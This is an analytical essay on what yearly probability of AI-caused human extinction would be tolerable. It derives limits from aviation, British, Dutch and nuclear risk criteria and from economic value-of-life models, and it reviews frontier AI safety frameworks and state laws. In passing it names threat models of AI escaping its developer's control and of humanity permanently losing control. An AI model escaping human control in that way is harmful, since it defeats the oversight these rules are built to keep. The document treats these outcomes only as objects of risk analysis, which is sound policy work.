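Aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour for one catastrophic failure condition becomes 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ a year for a system that runs all 8,760 hours of the year.

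An airliner crash might kill 200 people, and extinction would kill 40 million times as many. Dividing the limit by 40 million keeps the expected number of deaths the same:

8.8 × 10⁻⁶ / (4 × 10⁷) = 2.2 × 10⁻¹³ a year

HSE's criterion for large accidents is a single point on the F-N chart: 50 or more deaths, at most once in 5,000 years. A line through that point with a slope of −1 keeps frequency times deaths constant at 50 / 5,000, or 0.01:

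F(N) = 0.01 / N, so F(8 × 10⁹) = 1.25 × 10⁻¹² a year

The Dutch rule for chemical plants already has a formula, with a slope of −2:

F(N) = 10⁻³ / N², so F(8 × 10⁹) = 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year

The table compares these results with limits proposed by Kent and Russell. Kent derived his from a rule on nuclear waste by holding expected deaths constant, while Russell reduced a nuclear limit by a much smaller factor. In the interview that Whitworth reports, Russell used "per year" only for the chance of a meltdown. Shortform's *The man who wrote the book on AI* (2025), a summary of a podcast interview with him, also gives 1 in 100 million as an annual limit for catastrophe, so the table treats his figures as annual.

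| Precedent or proposal | How it reaches extinction | Highest yearly probability | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, upper limit for the public | Unchanged | 10⁻⁴ | 800,000 |
| Aviation, one failure condition | Hours converted to years | 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 70,000 |
| HSE, broadly acceptable risk | Unchanged | 10⁻⁶ | 8,000 |
| NRC, prompt death near a reactor | Unchanged | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4,000 |
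| Russell, looser figure | Nuclear limit divided by 10 | 10⁻⁸ | 80 |
| Russell, stricter figure | Nuclear limit divided by 100 | 10⁻⁹ | 8 |
| HSE, 50 or more deaths | Slope of −1 | 1.25 × 10⁻¹² | 0.01 |
| Aviation, one failure condition | Scaled from 200 deaths | 2.2 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.002 |
| Kent, present population | Scaled from about 5 deaths | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000008 |
| Kent, with future generations | Scaled to 10¹⁷ lives | 10⁻²² | 8 × 10⁻¹³ |
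| Netherlands, chemical plants | Slope of −2 | 1.6 × 10⁻²³ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ |

The last column counts only people alive today. Even so, the Dutch rule, a working standard for chemical plants, is six times stricter than Kent's limit of 10⁻²², which may look extravagant because it protects a billion years of descendants.

### Which choices produce the spread

HSE's criterion for 50 deaths, carried over unchanged, would allow extinction a yearly probability of 1 in 5,000. The Dutch rule at 8 billion deaths is stricter by a factor of about 10¹⁹. That factor is the product of three others:

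1. Choice of regulator: at 50 deaths, the Dutch rule is 500 times stricter than HSE's.
2. Scaling by deaths: 8 billion is 160 million times 50, so holding expected deaths constant divides the limit by 160 million.
3. Slope: changing it from −1 to −2 divides the limit by another 160 million.

Choosing the Dutch regulator over the British one therefore accounts for fewer than three of the nineteen orders of magnitude. Scaling and slope account for the other sixteen, and both are choices of the exponent α in the formula for an F-N line. Carrying a limit over unchanged is the same as setting α to 0. For a line that starts at 50 deaths, raising α by only a quarter tightens the limit for 8 billion deaths by a factor of 112. That is slightly more than the gap between the British rule for transporting dangerous goods, which Ehrhart and colleagues list among the loosest limits in their survey, and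 Hong Kong's rule for hazardous installations, which they list among the middling ones.

HSE's criterion with a slope of −1 allows an extinction probability of 1.25 × 10⁻¹² a year. The next table shows how this figure changes as one choice is varied at a time.

| Change | New yearly limit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Start from the British rule for transporting dangerous goods, 0.1 / N | 1.25 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10 times looser |
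| Start from Hong Kong's rule, 10⁻³ / N | 1.25 × 10⁻¹³ | 10 times stricter |
| Start from Kent's reading of nuclear waste policy | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2,000 times stricter |
| Ignore the number of deaths | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 160 million times looser |
| Use a slope of −2 above 50 deaths | 7.8 × 10⁻²¹ | 160 million times stricter |
| Make the same figure cover ten years | 1.25 × 10⁻¹³ | 10 times stricter |
| Count 10¹⁷ future lives | 10⁻¹⁹ | 12.5 million times stricter |

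The time unit matters little as long as nobody misreads it. Quoting aviation's hourly limit of 10⁻⁹ as a yearly limit would make it 8,760 times too strict, a larger error than picking the wrong industry would usually cause.

Whether AI is more like a reactor or a chemical plant therefore has little effect on the tolerable probability of extinction. That probability depends mostly on how much worse one large disaster is than many small ones, and regulators don't even agree on how to describe their answers to that question. Ehrhart and colleagues cite one set of guidelines that calls a slope of −1 "risk neutral" and maritime guidelines that recommend the same slope as an expression of risk aversion.

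Kent's principle that N deaths together are at least N times as bad as one means that the limit must fall at least as fast as 1/N, but it doesn't determine how much faster. The Dutch slope weights each death in proportion to the number of people killed, so a death in an extinction would count 800 million times as much as a death in an accident that killed ten. Dutch officials probably did not have such a ratio in mind.

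### Whether future generations count

Kent's allowance for future lives changes the limit almost as much as a full step in the slope. He found some support for it in the policy of the British radiation board whose rule he borrowed, which also required that people living at any time in the future get at least as much protection as people alive now. But that requirement concerns people who will live near buried waste. Extinction would prevent future people from existing, and Kent asked whether the harm would fall on the people who never live or on the present generation, which loses its successors. He thought both answers were partly right but raised difficulties.

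HSE also doesn't specify how large the allowance should be. It lists the fear of irreversible harm to future generations among the concerns a regulator might need to weigh, but says there are no agreed weights for them.

The effects of choosing a steeper slope and counting future lives also multiply. Putting 10¹⁷ lives into the Dutch formula gives a limit of 10⁻³⁷ a year, 10²⁵ times stricter than HSE's criterion at a slope of −1. A writer who does both because extinction is uniquely bad may be making the same adjustment twice.

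### Ten years, one decision or ten developers

If the yearly probability is p and stays constant, the probability over T years is:

1 − (1 − p)^T, or about T × p when p is small

HSE's threshold of 10⁻⁶ a year becomes about 10⁻⁵ over a decade, and its threshold of 10⁻⁴ a year becomes about 10⁻³. Multiplying by ten slightly overstates large risks. A yearly risk of 1%, for example, comes to 9.6% over ten years rather than 10%.

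The CERN group made a serious mistake in this conversion, as Kent pointed out. From its bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ on the risk from running the Brookhaven collider for ten years, the group concluded that the machine could safely run for 500 million years. That is 50 million decades, and 50 million × 2 × 10⁻⁸ is 1, so a collider with a risk at the bound would be expected to destroy the Earth once in that period, with a 63% chance of doing so at least once.

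Some decisions create their risk all at once. A company that publishes a model's weights can't spread the risk over several years, so a regulator has to decide how many years' allowance one decision may use. At HSE's lower boundary, a decision could carry a 1-in-a-million risk of extinction if it used one year's allowance, or 1 in 100,000 if it used a decade's. Compton's reported limit for the atomic bomb test, three in a million, equals three years' allowance. Allowing a decade's worth in advance is generous, because a developer could use all of it immediately and then request more.

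Dividing a worldwide limit among developers makes each share stricter. Suppose that the world tolerates a yearly extinction risk of 1 in a million from AI, that ten developers share it equally, and that each makes four major training or release decisions a year:

10⁻⁶ / (10 × 4) = 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per decision, or 1 in 40 million

HSE instead applies its limit of 1 in 5,000 a year to each industrial site separately, so if Britain had 1,000 sites exactly at the limit, an accident with 50 or more deaths would happen about every five years. Most people live near few such sites or none, which makes separate limits more defensible for chemical plants than for AI. An equal division assumes that the regulator knows how many developers there are. If an eleventh developer were given the same limit as the existing ten, and theirs weren't lowered, the total permitted risk would rise by a tenth.

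Together, these adjustments can amount to a factor of 40 or 100, which matters to a company that has to comply, but their effect is tiny compared with that of a change of slope.

### Lines drawn for smaller accidents

F-N lines cover accidents of up to some thousands of deaths. The Swiss upper limit, as Ehrhart and colleagues report it, runs from 10 deaths to 10,000. Extending it to 8 billion deaths would add a section nearly twice as long as the line itself, even on a logarithmic chart. HSE's criterion is a single point, though HSE refers readers to techniques for calculating limits for other numbers of casualties.

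Extrapolating to extinction is doubtful partly because of the distance and partly because the meaning of the harm changes. On a straight line with a slope of −1, 8 billion deaths count as about 1% worse than 7.9 billion, even though 100 million people would survive the smaller disaster and might rebuild. Kent asked whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone, and thought too few people had debated the question for anyone to know the general view. If it would be far worse, the tolerable probability should drop sharply at extinction, and the way regulators treat chemical plants cannot show by how much.

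HSE believes that society rejects some risks because the consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood". Taken literally, that would replace the line with an even stricter rule, a ban like those in Hong Kong and Belgium for accidents with more than 1,000 deaths.

Natural risks already exceed some of these extended limits. The risk of extinction from a large asteroid, about 10⁻⁹ a year on Kent's lower figure, is 800 times HSE's limit at a slope of −1. A regulator who set the limit of tolerable risk at 10⁻¹² a year would therefore be asking for a level of safety that humanity has never had. The limit could still be reasonable, because people can avoid building a dangerous machine more easily than they can stop an asteroid.

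Estimates of AI risk also often include outcomes other than the death of all 8 billion people. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people who give a probability of "doom" mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. At a slope of −1, the limit for a collapse that killed 1 billion people would be 8 times looser than the limit for extinction, and at a slope of −2 it would be 64 times looser. Permanent loss of control might kill nobody. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines it as people losing any real influence over their future, even if they survive and prosper. An F-N line can't set a limit for that outcome because it applies only to deaths.

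### Why nobody can verify one in a trillion

The most direct way to verify a limit is to wait. To show with 95% confidence that a yearly probability is below 1.25 × 10⁻¹², an observer would need a record without a catastrophe that lasted:

3 / (1.25 × 10⁻¹²) = 2.4 trillion years

That is about 170 times the age of the universe. A clean record would also be weaker evidence than usual, because anyone alive to check it would find that extinction hadn't happened.

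Nature sometimes provides a longer experiment, such as the Moon's survival under cosmic rays, which gave the collider's cautious bound of 1 in 100,000. In a note added in 2015, Kent explained that even this bound came from an undemanding test, because the Moon would still have had about a 37% chance of surviving if the collider's risk had been exactly at the bound. Using a conventional 95% confidence level would have roughly tripled the bound. AI developers lack even this evidence, because frontier models have no natural counterpart.

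Engineers usually reach very small probabilities by multiplying larger ones. For a train carrying dangerous goods, Ehrhart and colleagues break the chance of an explosion into three parts:

P(accident) × P(release, given an accident) × P(ignition, given a release)

Engineers can estimate the first probability from railway records, the second from physical models and the third from experiments. Similarly, four safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 times would all fail with a probability of 10⁻¹² if their failures were independent. But if there is a 1-in-a-million chance that one hidden flaw defeats all four, the total probability is about 10⁻⁶, a million times higher, and improving any single safeguard hardly changes it. To confirm 10⁻¹², the engineers would have to be confident that the chance of such a flaw is below one in a trillion.

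Even the collider, a machine built on well-tested physics, had this problem. Kent noted that the astronomical bounds on its risk also relied on theory, so one mistake could have weakened both the bounds and the theoretical case for its safety. Sienicki and Sienicki divide a possible AI extinction into steps, including the spread of harm, failed attempts to stop it and a failure to recover. They warn that blocking one path leaves other paths and shared weaknesses. They assign no probabilities to the steps, so the steps can't be multiplied to estimate the overall probability of extinction.

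Regulators of chemical plants rarely try to prove extremely small risks in this way. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites that store large amounts of dangerous substances, calls for more evidence where the risk is higher. For a broadly acceptable risk, a company may rely on following codes, standards and good practice, if these are current and relevant to its operations. This works because decades of accidents have shown which practices keep chemicals contained. Frontier AI developers have far less such experience, so following the industry's current practice is poor evidence that a model's risk is tiny.

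### What an unverifiable limit can exclude

A regulator can tell that a risk is too high without measuring it precisely. A bathroom scale can show that a parcel weighs more than a kilogram, even though it can't show that the parcel weighs less than a milligram. Similarly, a regulator that could never confirm that a particular model's risk was as low as 10⁻¹² might still have good reason to think it was far higher.

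Hubinger's estimate of about 1% a year is above every limit for extinction in the first table, and is 8 billion times HSE's criterion at a slope of −1. Anyone who accepts his estimate can therefore conclude that the risk is intolerable without first choosing an industry or a slope. HSE's guidance on chemical sites requires an operator to reduce an intolerable risk "almost irrespective of cost". Axios makes the point without citing a limit, by imagining that Boeing's head of safety announces a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe. Passengers would not need to know the rule of one in a billion per flight-hour to refuse that risk.

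For this purpose, a limit of 10⁻⁴ works almost as well as a limit of 10⁻¹², and a regulator could realistically gather enough evidence to show that a system meets it. The regulator would have to be more than 99% sure that Hubinger was wrong and the true risk was negligible. HSE's criterion at a slope of −1 would require odds of 8 billion to one, and nobody can be that sure about a new AI system. The stricter limit would therefore amount to a ban on all frontier models, including any harmless ones. Someone who wants a ban can argue for it directly, without deriving it from an accident criterion for chemical plants.

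The reply also persuades only people who take a risk of around 1% seriously. The highest estimate Axios reports is 99.99%, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. The computer scientist Yann LeCun calls any such number a wild guess and thinks an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Suppose someone who shares LeCun's view puts the yearly risk of extinction at 1 in 10 million. That would be within both of HSE's individual limits and the NRC's goal, but 10 times Russell's looser limit and 80,000 times HSE's criterion at a slope of −1. At that level, whether the risk is tolerable depends almost entirely on how the regulator scales the limit with the number of deaths, and better evidence about the model would be unlikely to change the answer.

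## Using the same value of life instead of the same level of risk

A regulator can also be consistent without choosing a level of risk in advance. It can put the same price on every life and let each technology's benefits determine how much risk is tolerable. The price is the value of a statistical life, the sum that regulators count as the benefit of preventing one expected death. American agencies use about $10 million or more, according to the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*

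At that price, a 1-in-a-million risk of death costs the person who bears it $10, so a technology that imposes the risk must give her at least $10 of benefit. Suppose instead that AI permanently raised her consumption by 10%. If she spends $40,000 a year and has 40 years to live, the gain is worth $160,000 before discounting, which would compensate her for a much larger risk:

($4,000 × 40) / $10 million = 1.6%

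Shipping regulators similarly kept deaths in proportion to revenue, but this method uses the value of what people gain instead of company revenue.

### Jones's rule for when to stop

An earlier paper, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published in 2024, asks how long a benevolent planner should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. The derivation has four steps:

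1. Each year of AI raises everyone's consumption by a rate g and carries a probability δ of extinction. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT).
2. The planner chooses T to maximise expected welfare, e^(−δT) × u(c). Here u(c) is the yearly utility, or wellbeing, that a person gets from consumption c, and death counts as zero. Population and the discount rate affect gains and losses equally, so they cancel out.
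3. One more year of AI costs δ × u(c) in expected utility. It gains g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one extra dollar.
4. Dividing both by c × u′(c) gives the rule. The planner continues as long as δ × v(c) ≤ g, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)).

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Spreading a $10 million value of life over 40 remaining years gives $250,000 a year, and average American consumption is about $40,000, so v(c) is now about 6.

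Jones supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year and tries a yearly extinction risk of 1%, a figure he calls "completely made up". The planner should then stop using AI when v(c), the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, reaches 10% / 1% = 10. That ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for another dollar.

How fast it rises depends on the utility function. With log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and v(c) = 6 + ln(c/c₀). This reaches 10 after 40 years, when consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. The probability of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. The planner therefore accepts a 1-in-3 chance of ending humanity for a 2-in-3 chance of making everyone 55 times richer. For comparison, American GDP per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870.

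If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner should stop when v(c) reaches 5. Since v(c) is already 6, the AI should never run. Starting it is worthwhile only if the yearly risk is at most 10% / 6, or about 1.7%, whatever the utility function. Hubinger's estimate of about 1% a year is below this limit, though it is far above every limit derived from safety regulation.

### Risk aversion and longer lives

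Economists measure risk aversion with γ, which describes how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. Log utility has a γ of 1. When γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, however much people consume. With γ = 2, v(c) = 7c/c₀ − 1, which reaches 10 after only four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher. The accumulated extinction risk by then is 4%. With γ = 3, the accumulated risk is 2%.

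The drop occurs because utility has a ceiling. With γ = 2, average Americans already have six-sevenths of the highest utility that consumption can provide, so in this model even unlimited wealth could not justify more than a 1-in-7 chance of extinction.

Jones's second model makes the risk immediate, so that AI either kills everyone at the start or never does. The planner compares AI with an ordinary future in which consumption grows by 2% a year, and accepts any risk below:

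δ* = 1 − W(without AI) / W(with AI)

W is the discounted welfare of everyone who lives if nothing goes wrong. With γ = 2 and Jones's other assumptions, the ordinary future is worth 325 years of present consumption for each person now alive, and a future with 10% growth is worth about 342. The cutoff is therefore 1 − 325/342, or about 4.9%. The table shows how the cutoff changes with risk aversion and with what AI provides.

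| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Halving the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Extra years don't lose their value the way extra dollars do, so a planner deciding whether to use AI is trading one chance of dying for another. A cautious planner who would refuse a 3% risk for unlimited wealth would accept a 26% risk for a doubled lifespan and faster growth. But the planner in Jones's model can choose only between AI now and no AI ever. Jones acknowledges that delaying AI until developers can reduce the risk may be better, and a planner with that option has much less reason to accept 26%.

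### A cutoff of 0.28%

Two other economists, Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, first circulated in 2025, reach a much stricter result for transformative AI, which they define as AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. In their baseline, the economy grows by 30% a year with such AI and 1.75% without it, γ is 1.5 and the discount rate is 3%. If the AI's goals conflict with human flourishing, everyone dies at once. Otherwise it stays safe for ever. The planner accepts a one-off risk of extinction of up to 0.28%. (The text of the paper misprints this as 0.0028%, but the table gives the probability as 0.0028.)

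Most of the gap between this cutoff and Jones's comes from the value of life. Jones adjusts each utility function so that a year of life is worth six years of present consumption. Growiec and Prettner instead fix the level of consumption at which life has no value, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that much. With γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth 2 × (√47,000 − 1), or about 430 years of consumption, roughly 70 times the value that American regulators use. Changing only the value of life in their baseline to Jones's raises the cutoff to about 16%. A cutoff of 0.28% may still be a sensible tolerance, but someone who cites it is not applying the value of life that regulators use elsewhere.

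In some of their cases, the planner should never develop transformative AI. In one, the yearly extinction risk keeps growing with consumption and the AI doesn't reduce it, so extinction is eventually certain. With γ at 1.5 or 2, the planner rejects the AI even if the risk grows extremely slowly, and faster economic growth doesn't change that. With γ at 0.7 and the rest of the baseline unchanged, the planner accepts any one-off risk short of certain extinction.

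Evidence on the value of life doesn't clearly favour the cautious values of γ. Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, points to studies in which the value of a statistical life rises by 0.5% to 1% when income rises by 1%. In Jones's framework, this implies a γ between 0.3 and 0.8. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1 because most estimates of individual risk aversion are above 1. Jones also finds values of 1 or less unappealing, because they imply that unlimited consumption is worth any risk except certain extinction. A regulator who borrowed the $10 million figure would still have to choose γ, and raising it from 1 to 3 lowers Jones's cutoff for 10% growth from about 35% to 2%.

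### Why a tolerable risk can still be worth reducing

Jones's 4.9% is 4,900 times the risk that HSE's "broadly acceptable" level would allow over a decade. HSE's level stays the same however useful the technology is, but with a fixed price per life, the tolerable risk grows with the benefits, and those are enormous if AI raises everyone's income by 10% a year.

The same value of life also justifies spending a lot to reduce a risk that is already tolerable. At $10 million per life, saving 10,000 lives is worth $100 billion. The United States has about 340 million people, so cutting the probability of extinction by 1 in 34,000 saves 10,000 American lives in expectation. Spending $100 billion on safety is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the probability by at least that much, even counting only American lives. This resembles ALARP without the upper limit on risk, because the planner may run a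 large risk but must keep paying for reductions that are worth their cost.

Jones's 2025 paper tries to work out how much to spend on reducing AI risk. It starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in lost activity to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those it threatened. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the average American produces in a year.

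Jones's baseline model assumes a 1% chance of extinction in ten years' time. Unlimited spending could remove half of this risk, and spending one year's GDP would reduce it to 0.75%. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. He then runs the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including initial risks between 0% and 2%. Across these runs, the best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP a year. Spending at least 1% is justified in 65% of the runs, and no spending is justified in 33%, where the risk is very small or hard to reduce.

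These percentages look too high by Jones's own value of life. Removing the whole 1% risk would be worth $100,000 a person, or about 12% of GDP a year for ten years. Yet the recommended spending in the model is 15.8% a year to remove only a third of that risk. The model seems to include only one year of lost consumption, although the spending lasts ten years. Counting all ten years lowers the recommended spending to zero in the baseline case, but it is still about 8% of GDP a year if the initial risk is 5%, the lower of the two medians in the 2023 survey of AI experts.

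The argument for a smaller programme is stronger. In a talk in August 2025, Jones said that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, was straightforward to justify. The first projects are likely to be the most productive, and together they would need to achieve only the 1-in-34,000 reduction. Actual spending appears to be far lower. Lashkari put all American investment in AI at about 1% of GDP, and safety research can only be part of that. Growiec's *the economics of p doom* describes spending on the risk as "close to zero dollars".

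Lashkari also doubts the comparison with Covid-19, because everyone could see who was dying and what lockdowns cost, while both the danger from AI and the ways to reduce it are unclear. He suggests climate change, on which the United States spends about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP, as another comparison. Jones concedes that few people think 4% was the right amount to give up for Covid-19.

### From small risks to everyone's death

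Regulators apply the $10 million figure to small changes in risk. Someone who would accept $10 for a 1-in-a-million chance of death might well refuse $5 million for an even chance, although the price per unit of risk is the same. Jones's models account for part of this, since money loses value as people get richer, but they still extend a price for small risks to gambles of 5% or 33% that nobody has been observed to take. Growiec and Prettner add that the γ that describes how people spread consumption over their lives may not describe how they feel about extinction. The objection is weaker against the case for spending, because a reduction of 1 in 34,000 is the kind of small change for which regulators use the figure.

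A separate problem is that Jones's planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's risk is the same. Jones admits that many people would disagree, and that their view could lead to stricter cutoffs. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) gives one reason for treating the two differently: people can partly make up for individual deaths by having children, but nothing makes up for extinction. It also finds that acknowledging the risk of extinction makes people more impatient, and so less willing to pay to prevent it. If that is right, what people would pay for safety is a poor measure of how bad extinction would be.

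In their later paper, Growiec and Prettner suggest that a higher discount rate can represent any extra weight people put on extinction. That seems inadequate, because a discount rate changes how much later years count, while the objection is that losing everyone is worse than the sum of the separate deaths. A better reply is that if extinction is worse than that sum, Jones's cutoffs are too high, and the case for spending on safety is stronger than he claims.

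The answer can also change if the planner is unsure of the probability. Lashkari suggests that the planner might act on the highest probability of catastrophe she finds credible. Under that rule, a planner with log utility in Jones's first model who thought the yearly risk could be either 1% or 2% would shut the AI down instead of running it for 40 years.

### Future people and unequal gains

The spending model gives no weight to people not yet born. Including one future generation the size of the present population raises the baseline recommendation from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP, though both figures have the problem of the missing years.

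Giving more weight to future people can lower or raise the highest risk worth accepting. In Jones's case of unlimited consumption with γ = 2, it lowers the cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, it raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%. Jones explains this with a world where the same number of people are born every year. If they live for 200 years instead of 100, twice as many are alive at any time, so a planner who adds up everyone's years of life would accept a 50% chance of extinction in exchange for the longer lives. Anyone who values the existence of new generations, and not only the total years lived, can reject that trade.

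The models also assume that everyone shares the gains. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American would accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4% for 10% growth, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept only 0.8%. Poor people would therefore have the most reason to accept the risk, but only if AI made them richer. If the gains went to shareholders in a few countries, most people would bear the same risk for almost no benefit. Governments could tax the winners and compensate everyone else, but there is no guarantee that they would.

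A benevolent planner is also unlikely to make the choice. Growiec and Prettner expect that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will decide, and that these people are probably much less averse to the risk than most of those they would expose to it. A company also ignores most of the harm to others when it decides how fast to move. Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. This would make developers bear some of the cost of the risk they create, but the people exposed to it still could not refuse it.

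## What drafters of frontier AI thresholds took from other industries

Drafters of frontier AI rules have borrowed the vocabulary and many of the procedures of older safety regulation, but not a limit on probability. Several specify how many deaths count as a catastrophe, but the state laws, the European code and the twelve company frameworks rated in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) all omit the probability of catastrophe at which a developer must stop. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, finds that no major jurisdiction has set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI and that current AI standards deal almost entirely with process.

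### "Intolerable" risk at Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks from a model "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) quotes the terms. A company could define its thresholds by what a model can do, by estimates of risk, by the safeguards in place or by how people use the model, so it did not have to specify a probability. At the same summit, 27 countries and the European Union said they would also work on thresholds before the next summit in February 2025.

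HSE also calls some risks intolerable, but it applies the word to the risk that remains with an operator's precautions in place, which it compares with a number such as 1 in 10,000 a year. A Seoul threshold mainly marks the point at which a company needs precautions. A model that crosses it can still go on sale with safeguards, and the commitments don't specify how much risk may remain.

The idea of intolerable AI risk has a second origin. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces it to arms control, humanitarian law and the ethics of absolute prohibitions. The treaty on biological weapons bans them outright and sets no tolerable yearly chance of an attack. Drafters with that kind of rule in mind had no reason to look for a probability.

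### The company frameworks

The research organisation METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the purpose of such a policy as keeping risks at "an acceptable level". By METR's count, reported in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), nine of the twelve existing policies have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment, and eight have conditions for halting development.

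Anthropic's first policy followed the pattern of biosafety levels, which depend on long experience with known organisms. Anthropic had to write both the list of dangers and the list of precautions itself, and it left parts of them for later. The May 2025 version still did not define the safeguards for the fourth safety level.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. It also dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Biosafety has no such exception, so a laboratory that handles Ebola can't relax its precautions just because a rival is careless. Anterola and colleagues add that the new version has no threshold for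 cyberattacks. In the old version, Anthropic had listed them as a possible danger but called the right threshold "not clear at present".

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Google DeepMind instead asks whether a model gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is a standard idea in risk engineering, but DeepMind doesn't say how much is too much.

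The most precise threshold in any of these documents concerns AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's threshold is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company can measure that speed, but the framework doesn't convert it into a chance of harm.

Capability thresholds can still lead to burdensome precautions. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one kind to strengthen its safeguards, and it was rewriting its whole framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full cyber abilities.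 A nuclear operator in a similar position would also have to show how much risk remained after such restrictions.

OpenAI has also borrowed from general management standards. In May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices fit the new laws in California and Europe. The framework cites ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. That standard describes how to run a risk process and leaves the organisation to choose its own level of acceptable risk.

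### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code follows the usual order of risk management in other industries. A developer identifies the risks, estimates their probability and severity, compares them with acceptance criteria it wrote beforehand, and goes ahead only if the risks are acceptable.

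But the developer writes the criteria. The code calls for measurable tiers of risk, defined mainly by what a model can do. The developer may express its estimate of a risk as a range of percentages or in words such as "unlikely". Two companies could therefore follow every step and accept very different chances of the same disaster.

The code also requires a safety margin, which engineers often use. A bridge designed for 40 tonnes, for example, might carry a sign that limits lorries to 20. The margin in the code has to allow for tests that miss some of a model's abilities, later improvements to the model, and safeguards that work less well than expected. Suppose a company decides that a score of 80% on a biology test marks a dangerous model, and sets its limit at 70%, a margin of ten points. If better prompting later raises the model's score by fifteen points, the margin was too small. Even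 if it was large enough, nobody can tell how much ten points reduce the risk of an attack until someone works out how that risk rises with the score.

Developers can do less testing if a new model is similar to one whose risks they have good grounds to consider acceptable. The new model must score no higher on relevant tests, beyond a negligible margin of error, and have no known difference that would make it more dangerous. The developer can then skip evaluation by outside experts. American regulators similarly clear many medical devices by matching them with a device already on the market. The strict condition on test scores should prevent risk from rising gradually with each comparison, but it doesn't establish that the first model was safe enough.

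### A number of deaths without a frequency

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The law covers incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. It requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" instead of setting a numerical probability.

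New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. That version would also have forbidden developers to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. The state amended the act before it took effect, and Anterola and colleagues give the same figures for the amended version as for California.

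These figures include a number of deaths, N, but no frequency, F, so they specify only a position on the horizontal axis of an F-N chart. Safety regulators have set very different frequency limits for the same number of deaths. The table uses two upper limits from the survey by Ehrhart and colleagues, the British limit of 0.1 / N for transporting dangerous goods and the Dutch limit of 10⁻³ / N² for chemical plants.

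| Document | Size of the harm | Wording in place of a probability | Existing yearly limits for that many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Risk that a model will "materially contribute" to the harm | 1 in 500 to 1 in 2.5 million |
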